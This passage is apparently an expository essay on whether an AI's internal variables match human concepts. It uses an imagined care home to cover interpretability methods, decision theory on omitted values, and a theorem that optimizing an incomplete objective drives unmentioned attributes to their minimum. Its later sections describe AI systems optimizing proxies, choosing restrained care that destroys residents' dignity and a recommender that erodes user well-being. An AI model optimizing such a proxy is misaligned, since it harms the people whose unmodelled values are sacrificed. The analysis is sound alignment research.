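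Finally, we could report a range. For the two schedules in the table, human care leaves between 56% and 70% of residents in good health, so we can't tell whether machine care, at 69%, would be better. The range could become much wider once we include every schedule that an AI might invent, from neglect to excellent nursing. A range is still useful when it doesn't overlap with the range for the other option, because the choice of realization then can't change which option is better for health.

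If an AI maximizes health, the upper end of the range is a better prediction than the usual average, so the highest value is informative here even though Xia and Bareinboim consider it too extreme for ordinary use. But the range doesn't cover outcomes other than health. Even if every form of human care left between 56% and 58% of residents in good health, some forms could leave none of them with their dignity.

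## How much of a human causal model has been found in neural networks

The care home's AI model is imaginary, but researchers can look for counterparts of human variables in real neural networks. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can measure and change every internal value of a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy. In this research, the fine model is the network's computation, and the human model is an algorithm that people propose for the same task. Most of these algorithms have only one or two variables between the input and the output.

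### Swapping part of a network's state

Suppose we think a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school. It would add the ones digits, carry a 1 if their sum is 10 or more, and then add the tens digits and the carry. The carry is a variable in this human model, and we want to know whether it has a counterpart in the network.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs to test whether part of a network holds a variable from the human model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting networks, gives the example of 17 + 25 and 30 + 47. Only 17 + 25 needs a carry. In the human model, if we work out 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, the answer falls from 42 to 32. In the network, we run both sums and find the part of its internal state that supposedly holds the carry. We copy that part from the run on 30 + 47 into the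 run on 17 + 25, and let the network finish. An answer of 32 is evidence that we copied the carry.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the human model's prediction. Mueller and colleagues leave out inputs that the network gets wrong without any intervention. The score also depends on how we choose the pairs. If both sums need a carry, the swap should change nothing, so we would pass the test even if we copied something irrelevant. In MIB's addition task, half the pairs are random, and in the rest the swap should change the answer, so a swap with no effect would score about 25%.

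We also have to decide which part of the state to copy. At each layer, Llama-3.1-8B represents each piece of text as a list of 4,096 numbers, and the carry might be spread across many of them. Distributed alignment search looks for a few directions in this space that together hold the variable. For example, suppose a state has only two numbers and the variable is their sum. The state is (3, 1) in the run we want to change and (1, 5) in the run we copy from. Changing the first state's sum from 4 to 6, the sum of the second, while keeping its difference of 2 gives (4, 2).

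In general, if b is the state we want to change, s is the state we copy from, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new state is

b + R(Rᵀs − Rᵀb).

The search starts with random directions and adjusts them until the swaps produce the outputs that the human model predicts. It leaves the network and the human model unchanged. *PLOT* (2026) notes that the search covers only one place in the network at a time, so finding a variable may require repeating it at many places.

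### Answers, cities and the missing carry

Mueller and colleagues tested several human models in this way. The table shows the accuracy of distributed alignment search at the best layer of two networks:

| Task | Variable | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, colours | Position of the right answer | 93% | 91% |
| Multiple choice, colours | Answer letter | 97% | 100% |
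| Multiple choice, school science | Position of the right answer | 88% | 84% |
| Multiple choice, school science | Answer letter | 94% | 99% |
| Facts about cities | Continent | 85% | 83% |
| Facts about cities | Country | 67% | 64% |
| Facts about cities | Language | 70% | 70% |
| Two-digit addition | Carry | 35% | 65% |

The multiple-choice results are strong because the tests separate the position of the answer from its letter. Suppose one question labels its options A to D, and another labels them P to S and has Q as the right answer. If we copy the position from the second question into the first, the network should answer B, the letter in second place. If we copy the letter, it should answer Q. The search found different directions for position and letter.

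The results for cities are weaker than they look because a swap with no effect would already score about 50%. Half of the questions ask about an attribute other than the one swapped, so their answers should stay the same.

The carry is the clearest failure. Mueller and colleagues report results no better than chance in Gemma and only "faint signs of success" in Llama, even though Llama gets 96% of the additions right. They suggest that the networks may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that linear directions cannot capture. In a follow-up competition, one team added non-linear steps to the search. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised Llama's best score from 64% to 79% for country and from 70% to 79% for language, but the best score for the carry stayed at 65%.

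A later paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), suggests why the same network might not need a carry. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The network represents the months as points on a circle, so a natural human model is that the network moves six steps round the circle. Distributed alignment search located the starting month and the number of months to add, each with over 95% accuracy, just before a calculation in layer 18, and located the resulting month just after it. But the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the resulting month until layers 22 to 25.

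The network instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the network tended to answer February. When they copied states from month questions into additions, the network gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Two month questions with the answer March could produce different sums, 3 and 15. If the network were moving round a circle of 12 months, that difference would be lost.

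The human model was therefore right about the inputs and the output but wrong about the step between them. Feucht and colleagues also found that the network represents a sum by its position in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10 and other lengths. A network that adds this way may never calculate a separate carry.

### Variables that match only on some inputs

An intermediate score can mean that a variable has a partial counterpart. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding the inputs on which a match holds. They connect two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted result in both directions. They then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.

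In one experiment, Gemma-2 2B read a list of ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as who filled the cup. The human model has a variable for the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of all pairs of inputs were connected. The variable worked well when the statement was one of the first three or the last, and badly in between. A rule based on position alone picked out a group of new inputs with 90% accuracy, and a rule based on the network's internal features picked out one with 98%.

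A partial match can also occur when part of a network tracks a different variable from the one being tested. Li and colleagues trained a small network to calculate "(P and Q) or R", and found a part of it that passed about 78% of the tests for the output variable. The tests succeeded mainly when "P and Q" was false, in which case the output equals R, because that part of the network tracked only R. By repeating the method, they recovered every step of the calculation.

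Their result for language in Llama-3.1-8B is harder to interpret. Accuracy was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. If two cities share a language, swapping the language should change nothing, so swapping something irrelevant could produce the same high scores. The scores within each group are therefore little evidence that the network has a variable for language.

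### The non-linear representation dilemma

If a search limited to straight directions fails, we could allow more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the maps, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite pieces of text can.
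- No two inputs produce the same internal state at any layer.
- At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem is less surprising once we consider that a swap combines parts of two states, and that the combination usually never occurs when the network runs normally. Because the original states preserve all the information about both inputs, an unrestricted map can translate each combination into whichever internal state produces the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

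In their experiments, the maps succeeded even on networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the giver was named first or second. With a sufficiently complex map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models. Accuracy with linear maps followed the models' ability more closely and approached 100% only after training.

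If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network represents in a more complicated way, but if we allow every map, we will find variables that it doesn't use. A claim that a variable has or lacks a counterpart is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which maps are allowed. For example, the failure to find the carry with linear maps doesn't prove that it is absent.

The same applies to the care home. If any function of the AI model's internal state could count as dignity, almost every AI model would have a counterpart to dignity, including one that had learned nothing about people. We can distinguish mapped from unmapped variables only if we rule out most of these functions.

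### Restricting the maps and testing them on new inputs

One reply is to use only linear maps unless there is a specific reason to allow others. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this by noting that nobody then knew of a pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly. But small networks that learn to repeat sequences do represent causal variables this way, so the restriction is based on experience with particular networks.

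Linear maps can also give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the carry in Llama-3.1-8B using a map slightly more flexible than the usual rotation. The map was more flexible in only two dimensions, but the swaps now produced the changes that the human model predicted.

The researchers then examined the two dimensions and found that one direction separated sums that need a carry from sums that don't. A perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. The map had connected the two, so information about the carry in one sum changed the answer to another. To check whether the network makes this connection itself, the researchers removed both dimensions. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the network barely needed them. This is strong evidence that the network doesn't make the connection itself, but not proof, because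 networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

They call such a variable a parasite feature. They created one in a language model that follows ordinary grammar by finding a map for a rule English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They also prove that linear maps can create parasite features whenever certain conditions hold, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions.

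A search for dignity could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one reading in the AI model happens to differ between residents who keep their dignity and those who don't, and an unrelated reading records the dose of a drug that improves health. A map that connected the two could make "dignity" improve health by the amount the person expects. But changing this variable would change residents' medication, not how anyone behaves toward them.

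Another reply is to require that a map work on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their non-linear map on sentences with new names, it failed. This suggests that the map had memorized particular names rather than captured how the network identifies the giver. But testing on new inputs doesn't expose every false counterpart. The parasite features worked on held-out test examples because new sums of the same kind have the same two directions.

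It therefore seems reasonable to require good results on genuinely different inputs, as well as evidence that the network uses the variable when nobody intervenes. One way to get that evidence is to remove the proposed counterpart, as in the parasite experiment. Even these tests can't show that a variable has no counterpart, only that a particular kind of search failed where researchers looked.

### Which human concepts do language models recover?

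None of these experiments looked for anything like health or dignity. Other researchers study a wider range of concepts by comparing a model's answers with people's, which is easier but gives less evidence about the model's internal variables. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model ratings of about 4,400 words on features such as how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it through each sense, and how much they use each part of the body to interact with it.

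The models resembled people most on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and least on movement features. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features, so part of the gap seems to depend on the training data, and other kinds of data might reduce it further.

Dignity in a care home may depend partly on what it feels like when somebody else washes, lifts or undresses you, so models may not recover it as well as they recover other abstract concepts. Even if a model's ratings matched people's, that wouldn't show that the model has a counterpart to dignity, because a model can predict what people say about dignity without representing it.

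### Concept bottlenecks with incomplete lists

We can build a network that has to use human variables, rather than search for them after training. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of human concepts from its input, then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One of their networks estimated features such as bone spurs from knee X-rays and used them to grade arthritis. A doctor who disagreed about a feature could correct it and see how the grade changed.

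The design works well if the list contains everything relevant to the outcome. If it doesn't, the network either predicts less accurately or needs another way to pass on the missing information. Designers sometimes add extra values with no assigned meaning to carry it. The information in these values affects what happens when somebody changes a concept on the list.

Suppose a bottleneck model of the care home predicts health (H), and its list contains who gives care (A) but not dignity (D). We take residents with human carers, 56% of whom are in good health, and change A to machine care while leaving the extra channel as it was. The correct prediction is 69%, but the network's prediction depends on the channel:

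| What the extra channel carries | Predicted good health after changing A |
|---|---|
| Whether each resident keeps their dignity | 84% |
| Who gives care and whether each resident keeps their dignity, with A on the list ignored | 56% |
| Information independent of who gives care | 69% |

In the first row, the channel still describes residents as they were under human care, so the network makes the same mistake as a model that fixes dignity at its old rate instead of marginalizing over it.

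In the second row, information about a listed concept has leaked into the channel. The network can then predict health accurately without using A on the list, and changing A has no effect. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal either problem, because A and the channel always agree until someone intervenes.

Training the network to keep the channel independent of A corrects the average prediction. The channel then works like the noise term for dignity in the marginal model, if A and H have no common cause.

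Information can leak even without an extra channel. Many bottleneck models represent a yes-or-no concept as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose 0 means that a resident's carers are human. A network could use 0.01 for residents who have human carers and keep their dignity, and 0.02 for residents who have human carers but don't keep it. It could then predict good health for 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. A person would read both numbers as confident predictions that the carers are human. If that person corrects them to exactly 0, the information about dignity disappears and the predictions may get worse, even though the correction was true.

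## Which values can be restated in mapped variables alone

An AI model with no counterpart to dignity (D) might still be good enough to act on if we can restate the person's wishes in terms of who gives care (A) and health (H). Whether we can depends on how the person values dignity and health together, and on how the available actions affect dignity.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some worlds, a genocide is under way in a remote country. The person usually doesn't notice and ranks those worlds as high as similar ones without a genocide. They notice only when the pictures include news coverage of mass graves, so the AI may conclude that they prefer mass killings to stay out of the news.

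The person wanted there to be no genocide, whether or not they would ever hear of one. Wentworth argues that people value the actual state of the world rather than their own estimate of it. For example, someone may hope that a person who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never find out whether they are.

People describe the state of the world with variables from their own models. They infer other people's happiness, and even the existence of trees, from what they see and hear, and some of the things they infer may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with a false belief that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do about this wish.

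The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables a person's values depend on, and what "correspond" should mean. Wentworth points out that an AI trying to help a person may make wrong predictions if it uses the person's model, but the quantities the person values may not be defined in a better model.

Observing the person's choices would not solve the problem. Choices depend on the person's estimates, so they can't show how the person would value a state they have misjudged. They also can't show how much the person values things that their choices never affect, such as the happiness of people they will never meet.

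For some decisions, we may not need the unmapped variables. Let x be the mapped variables and y the unmapped ones, and let U(x, y) be the person's utility. If the person would rank the options the same way whatever we assumed about y, an AI could use a ranking of x alone.

### Three kinds of independence

Decision theorists have studied when people can state preferences about some things without mentioning others. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives is the standard treatment, and three of its conditions apply here.

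The weakest condition is preferential independence. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) defines x as preferentially independent of y if the person's ranking of outcomes for x, when they are certain, is the same at every fixed value of y. Health meets this condition if the person prefers good health to poor health both with dignity and without it. "Who gives care" might not meet it. For example, a resident might prefer human carers if they treat her with dignity, but machines if she is going to be humiliated, because then nobody would see it. Her preference about carers reverses when dignity changes, so no ranking of carers alone can represent it.

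Utility independence extends the condition to gambles. It requires the person's ranking of gambles over x to be the same at every fixed value of y. Keeney notes that this is the stronger condition, because a sure outcome is a gamble with no uncertainty.

Suppose health has three levels, poor, fair and good. The person values them at 0, 8 and 10 points when they have dignity, and at 0, 2 and 10 when they don't. The order is the same either way, so preferential independence holds. Now suppose the person can choose between fair health for certain and a treatment that leads to good or poor health with equal probability. The treatment is worth 5 points on average, whether or not they have dignity. They should therefore choose fair health if they have dignity and the treatment if they don't, so utility independence fails. With a yes-or-no variable, utility independence can't fail while preferential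 independence holds, because gambles over the variable differ only in the chance of the better value.

Utility independence holds exactly when we can write

U(x, y) = f(y) + g(y)h(x), with g(y) always positive.

The unmapped variables can then change how much x matters, but not which gambles over x are better. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives an example with health and wealth. An agent assigns 5 points to having both, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. Health adds 4 points if the agent is wealthy and 2 if not. A higher chance of health is better either way, so health is utility independent of wealth.

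Additive independence, or additive separability, is stronger still. It requires the person to care only about the separate probabilities of x and y, not about which values of x occur with which values of y. This holds exactly when U(x, y) = f(x) + g(y). The care home's utility, 10H + 10D, has this form.

Bacchus and Grove's agent does not meet this condition. If all four combinations of health and wealth are equally likely, its expected utility is 2. If it has an equal chance of having both or neither, its expected utility is 2.5. Health and wealth each have a 50% chance in both cases, but the agent prefers to have them together.

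### What separability settles

If utility is additive, it is tempting to give an AI the part that refers to mapped variables and leave out the rest. But the difference in expected utility between two options is then

difference in E[f(x)] + difference in E[g(y)].

We can ignore the last term only if it is zero, as it is when both options give y the same distribution.

Machine care scores 1.3 points higher than human care on health but 5 points lower on dignity. An AI that considered only health would wrongly choose machine care, even though the person's utility is fully separable.

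Separability is more useful for decisions that don't affect dignity. Suppose a home with human carers can buy a vaccine that raises the share of residents in good health from 56% to 61%, and giving it doesn't otherwise change how staff treat residents. The vaccine is worth 0.5 points per resident, whatever share of them keep their dignity. This is true even if "dignity" has several rival meanings, provided the vaccine affects none of them.

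The weaker conditions cover fewer decisions. The table assumes that every option gives y the same distribution:

| Condition | Choices that a ranking of x can settle |
|---|---|
| Preferential independence | Between certain outcomes for x |
| Utility independence | Between gambles over x that are independent of y |
| Additive independence | Between any gambles over x |

To use any of these results, we have to know that an option doesn't change y's distribution. When y is dignity, we can't learn this from the AI model. We can infer it from the human model, but that model may be wrong. In the human model, dignity depends only on who gives care and on noise, so an option that changes health directly shouldn't change dignity. Restrained care is an exception, because strapping residents down also destroys their dignity.

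### Projected utility

Instead of dropping the unmapped variables, we can average over them. The projected utility of a state x of the mapped variables is

V(x) = E[U | x] = sum over y of P(y | x) U(x, y).

This is defined for any utility function, separable or not. In the care home, 48% of residents with human carers are in good health and keep their dignity, and another 8% are in good health without it. Dignity therefore survives in 48 of every 56 healthy residents, or 85.7%, and the projected utility of good health under human care is 10 + 8.57 = 18.57. The other values follow in the same way:

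| Who gives care | Health | Share who keep their dignity | Projected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human carers | Good | 85.7% | 18.57 |
| Human carers | Poor | 72.7% | 7.27 |
| Machines | Good | 39.1% | 13.91 |
| Machines | Poor | 9.7% | 0.97 |

An AI can use this table without a variable for dignity. It predicts good health for 56% of residents under human care, so it calculates 0.56 × 18.57 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 13.6. For machine care, it calculates 0.69 × 13.91 + 0.31 × 0.97 = 9.9. Both figures match the person's own expected utility exactly.

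In the table, a human carer is worth 4.66 points more than a machine when health is good, although the person does not value human carers for their own sake. The difference arises because residents with human carers are more likely to keep their dignity.

Leaving out A and projecting onto health alone can reverse the correct order of machine care and human care. Suppose again that half of all homes use machines. Then 60% of healthy residents and about 47% of unhealthy ones keep their dignity, so good health is worth 16 points and poor health 4.67. Machine care therefore scores 12.5 and human care 11.0.

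Economists use a similar average when they can't wait for the outcome they care about. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) defines the surrogate index as the expected long-term outcome given some short-term measurements and background facts. Besides a sound experiment, the method requires surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once we know the short-term measurements and background facts, knowing the treatment would not improve our prediction of the long-term outcome. Comparability, as *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states it, means that the relation between measurements and outcome is the same in the experiment as in the data used to estimate it.

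Projecting onto health alone violates surrogacy, because who gives care affects dignity by a route that doesn't pass through health. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that adding more short-term measurements makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect. That is why adding A to the projection helped. But the paper warns that an unobserved common cause of the short-term and long-term outcomes can still bias the index. In the worst case, the surrogate paradox, a change improves short-term engagement with a product while reducing the number of users who stay.

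### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage needed the same kind of average for the foundations of expected utility theory. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) starts from an idealized person who makes a single decision about how to live, with every possible consequence described in full. Real people consider smaller decisions in isolation. Savage calls the simplified setting of such a decision a small world and the full setting the grand world.

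In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The small world treats these as three certain outcomes, but the convertible will be worth its fragility only if Jones takes a long vacation somewhere warm, and the money will matter more if someone in the family falls ill. A consequence in the small world is therefore a gamble in the grand world. Savage shows that the consequence's utility in the small world is its expected utility in the grand world, so the small-world utility is a projected utility. Good health under human care is like the convertible, because its value depends on something the description leaves out.

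The probabilities are more of a problem, because a small world can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still imply the wrong ones. Savage calls such a world a pseudo-microcosm. As a simplified example, suppose that sun and rain are equally likely next summer, and that owning the convertible is worth 3 points to Jones if it is sunny and 1 if it rains, or 2 on average. A ticket that wins the convertible if it is sunny is then worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points to him. Someone who assumed that the convertible was always worth 2 points would infer that Jones thinks the chance of sun is 1.5 / 2 = 75%.

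Savage's condition for avoiding this is that

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′)

for any two small-world consequences f and f′ and any small-world event B that might occur. In other words, learning what happened in the small world must not change how much better one consequence is than another. This is plausible for a lottery, because the number on a ticket has nothing to do with the rest of a person's life. Savage thought that people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he could not find a usable test of the condition and called this "ground for caution". The choice of a care schedule is much less like a lottery draw. A schedule that affects health may also affect dignity, which determines how good the outcome is.

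Later writers disagree about how much this matters. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, says that Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, yet many of his successors treat it as the rational way to make every choice. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, argues that this should not be held against probabilistic decision theory alone, since a rival account of decision-making faces the same difficulty. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that people construct small worlds as frameworks for judgement. In his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the decision to a gambler's choice in a pure game of chance, and the analogy can be good or bad.

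Shafer's view applies well to the care home. The analogy is good when a manager chooses between ordinary human care and ordinary machine care, because dignity then varies among residents much as assumed in the table, but it is bad when an AI searches for an unusual schedule.

The average also depends on the person's attitude to risk. Thoma and Weisberg explain in *Risk writ large* (2017) that expected utility theory can merge detailed outcomes into coarse ones without changing an option's value, as long as each coarse outcome gets the average utility of the detailed ones. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which allows people to give less weight to the chance of doing better, doesn't have this property. Thoma and Weisberg consider a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 points, for a cautious person who squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. The gamble is worth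 5/9 of a point to this person, but 4/9 if the two lower outcomes are first merged into one and valued by the same rule.

If the person in the care home were cautious in this way, ordinary human care would be worth 10.05 points with health and dignity considered together, but only 9.07 after merging the outcomes with and without dignity. Projected utility is therefore exact only for people who maximize expected utility.

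Unmodelled correlations can also make a person seem to have a different attitude to risk. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* shows that Savage's axioms justify maximizing expected utility within a small world only if its gambles are independent of those in other small worlds. For Bacchus and Grove's agent, a 50% chance of health is a single gamble in a small world that contains only health, but its value is 2 if health is independent of wealth and 2.5 if the two always come together.

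*Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (Modica, 1991) considers people who suspect that their small world omits something but can't name it. They would rather have a good consequence itself than an action that seems certain to produce it, but if the consequence is bad, they prefer the action. The value of each action therefore moves toward a neutral point, and it moves further the less the person trusts their model. If the neutral point is 10 and the level of trust is 0.8, an action that seems certain to produce good health under human care is worth 10 + 0.8 × 8.57 = 16.86 instead of 18.57.

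Applying the same discount to every option never changes which one comes out best, even though this kind of caution seems sensible. To guard against restrained care, we would have to trust the model less for unusual schedules than for familiar ones.

### When actions change P(y | x)

The projected utilities in the care home come from residents whose health and dignity varied in the usual way. If doctors gave every resident with a human carer good health without affecting dignity, the table would predict 18.57 points. But 80% of these residents would keep their dignity, as before, so the true figure would be 10 + 8 = 18.

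The table's figure is too high because dignity improves health, so healthy residents are usually more likely than others to have kept their dignity. Once everyone is healthy regardless of dignity, good health is no longer evidence of it. The share of healthy residents who keep their dignity falls from 85.7% to 80%, even though no one loses dignity as a result.

The error is much larger for restrained care. It is worth only 7 points to the person, all from health, but its projected utility is 0.7 × 18.57 + 0.3 × 7.27 = 15.18. In the table, better health goes with more dignity, so this score would be correct only if about 82% of restrained residents kept their dignity, slightly more than under ordinary human care.

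| Option | Health alone | Projected utility | Person's own utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human care | 5.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Machine care | 6.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Human care, with good health for everyone | 10 | 18.57 | 18 |
| Restrained human care | 7 | 15.18 | 7 |

Among the three kinds of care that don't guarantee good health, projected utility ranks restrained care first, and the person ranks it last.

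Projection is exact when an action leaves P(y | x) unchanged. The action may change how often each state x occurs, but within each state, the unmapped variables y must keep the distribution we used to calculate V(x). If the action changes that distribution, the projected utility can be right only if the errors happen to cancel.

This condition differs from the one for ignoring y when utility is additive, which is that the action does not change the overall distribution of y. Switching from human to machine care changes how many residents keep their dignity, but not the share who keep it among healthy residents with machine carers. Projection therefore evaluates this choice correctly, while using health alone does not. Guaranteeing good health does not change how many residents keep their dignity, but it does change the relationship between health and dignity. Using health alone therefore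 gives the right gain over ordinary human care, 4.4 points, while projection overstates it as 4.97. Restrained care meets neither condition.

We could try to correct the table by calculating each entry from an intervention on both mapped variables. Under human care, 80% of residents keep their dignity whatever we do to their health, so good health would be worth 18 points and poor health 8. These values give the right answer both when doctors guarantee good health and under ordinary human care, where 0.56 × 18 + 0.44 × 8 = 13.6.

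This correction works for both cases only because the person's utility is additive. If the person instead assigned 20 points to having health and dignity together and nothing to either alone, ordinary human care would be worth 0.48 × 20 = 9.6 points and guaranteed good health 0.8 × 20 = 16. Only 56% of residents have good health under ordinary human care, so good health under human care would have to be worth 9.6 / 0.56 = 17.14 points to give the correct total for that action. It would have to be worth 16 points when good health is guaranteed, so no single value for that state of the mapped variables is right for both actions.

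The correction doesn't help with restrained care either, which would still score 15. The human model has no variable for restraint, so averaging differently can't give the right value.

### Whose probabilities?

Calculating V(x) also requires a source for P(y | x). In the care home example, these probabilities came from the human model. This is the natural choice when the AI model has no counterpart to y, because only the human model assigns y a probability. It also respects the person's own view of what their actions would achieve. If an AI combined the person's utility with beliefs they had no reason to trust, it could make plans they would reasonably reject.

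But the person's estimate that 30% of residents keep their dignity under machine care may be wrong, since it may be a guess about machines they have never seen. Projection makes this guess part of the AI's objective, so the AI has no reason to check it. The problem is worse for a concept that refers to nothing real. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and believes that burning candles pleases ghosts, projected utility will reward an AI for burning candles.

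The person's probabilities can also be hard to find out. *Uncertainty from the small to the large* (2021) studies an observer who sees a person's choices in two separate small worlds, but never sees a bet that depends on both. The observer can identify the person's utility for pairs of prizes and their beliefs about each world, but it is harder to identify how they think the worlds are correlated. In the care home example, this correlation affects the projected utilities. A person who believed that health and dignity were independent under human care would still value that care at 13.6 points, as the original person does, but their projected utilities for good and poor health would be 18 and 8 instead of 18.57 and 7.27.

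Instead of extracting probabilities, we could describe the AI's possible actions to the person and ask for a ranking. Wentworth finds that this still relies on the person's expectations. People can't work out all the effects of an advanced AI's actions, and some actions may not fit into their model at all. He gives the example of explaining genetic engineering to someone from before modern science.

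The AI's probabilities would be better informed, but they are mainly available in the cases where we need them least. If dignity has a counterpart that the search missed, the AI model can give an accurate P(y | x), but once we find that counterpart, dignity is a mapped variable and we no longer need a projection. If dignity has rival counterparts, the AI can calculate a projection for each, but better predictions would not help us choose between them. Replacing D with a prediction of what the person will believe about dignity would bring back the problem in Wentworth's hidden genocide example.

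A compromise is to use the AI's predictions for x and the human's probabilities for y given x. This works if the two models agree about x. If the AI instead predicts good health for 75% of residents under machine care, while the human model predicts 69%, the combined calculation gives 0.75 × 13.91 + 0.25 × 0.97 = 10.7 points.

Whether that is right depends on why the human model was wrong. Perhaps machines treat residents better than the person thought, and 50% keep their dignity. By the human model's equation, 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 75% would then be in good health, and machine care would be worth 7.5 + 5 = 12.5 points. Or perhaps 30% keep their dignity, as the person thought, and machines are better at medicine. Machine care would then be worth 7.5 + 3 = 10.5 points. The combined figure matches neither of these totals.

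We could ask what the person would believe after considering the AI's evidence, so that their probabilities improve without the AI's simply replacing them. If the person trusts the AI's predictions about health, they would accept the 75% figure, but they would still have to decide whether to revise their beliefs about dignity or about medicine. More health data would not settle this without further assumptions, because both revisions predict the same share of residents in good health. The person would need evidence about how machines treat residents, and would have to judge for themselves which kinds of treatment preserve dignity.

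## What happens when only the mapped variables are optimized

If dignity (D) has no counterpart in the AI model, an objective built from mapped variables can refer to who gives care (A) and to health (H), but not to dignity itself. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) uses the term "subset proxy" for an objective that depends on only some of the things a person values. Projected utility is a subset proxy because it takes only mapped variables as inputs. In the care home, both projected utility and health alone ranked restrained care above ordinary human care. A simple mathematical model shows when to expect this kind of failure in general.

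### A model of incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a state of the world, s, by L numbers. Each number is the level of one attribute that a person values. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- The person's utility U(s) is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The function C is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up resources.
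- Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.
- The AI's objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those J.

The AI moves the world through feasible states until its objective is as high as possible, or raises that objective without limit. Nothing else about its method matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had in mind attributes that designers forget or can't measure, but the mathematics is the same if an attribute is missing because the map gives it no counterpart.

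Their Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective doesn't mention ends up at its minimum. Suppose one of these attributes were above its minimum in the final state. The AI could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the objective's value, and then spend those resources on an attribute that the objective does mention. This would raise the objective's value, so the AI would not have stopped at that state.

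Optimizing only the mapped variables isn't always bad for the person. If the unmentioned attributes matter little, the person's own best state might also have those attributes at their lowest values.

### Four attributes of a recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest when all four equal 5, for a total of 20.

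The designers can measure revenue and engagement most easily, so the objective mentions only those two. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. If it treats the two attributes in each pair alike, it might pass through these states:

| State | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Total utility |
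|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the best point | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers benefit at first, and most of the harm comes late. Between the last two rows, the objective rises by about 2 points while total utility falls by more than 5.

Whether the system does harm overall depends on the attributes' starting values. If all four began at 3, total utility would rise from 12 to 14.1, and the designers would be better off.

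### Theorem 2 and the floor

Theorem 2 gives the conditions for unlimited harm. It states that the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every number u if and only if the following holds: for every u, every objective of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute k, there is some number B such that, if the floor of k is below B, optimization eventually brings utility down to u or lower.

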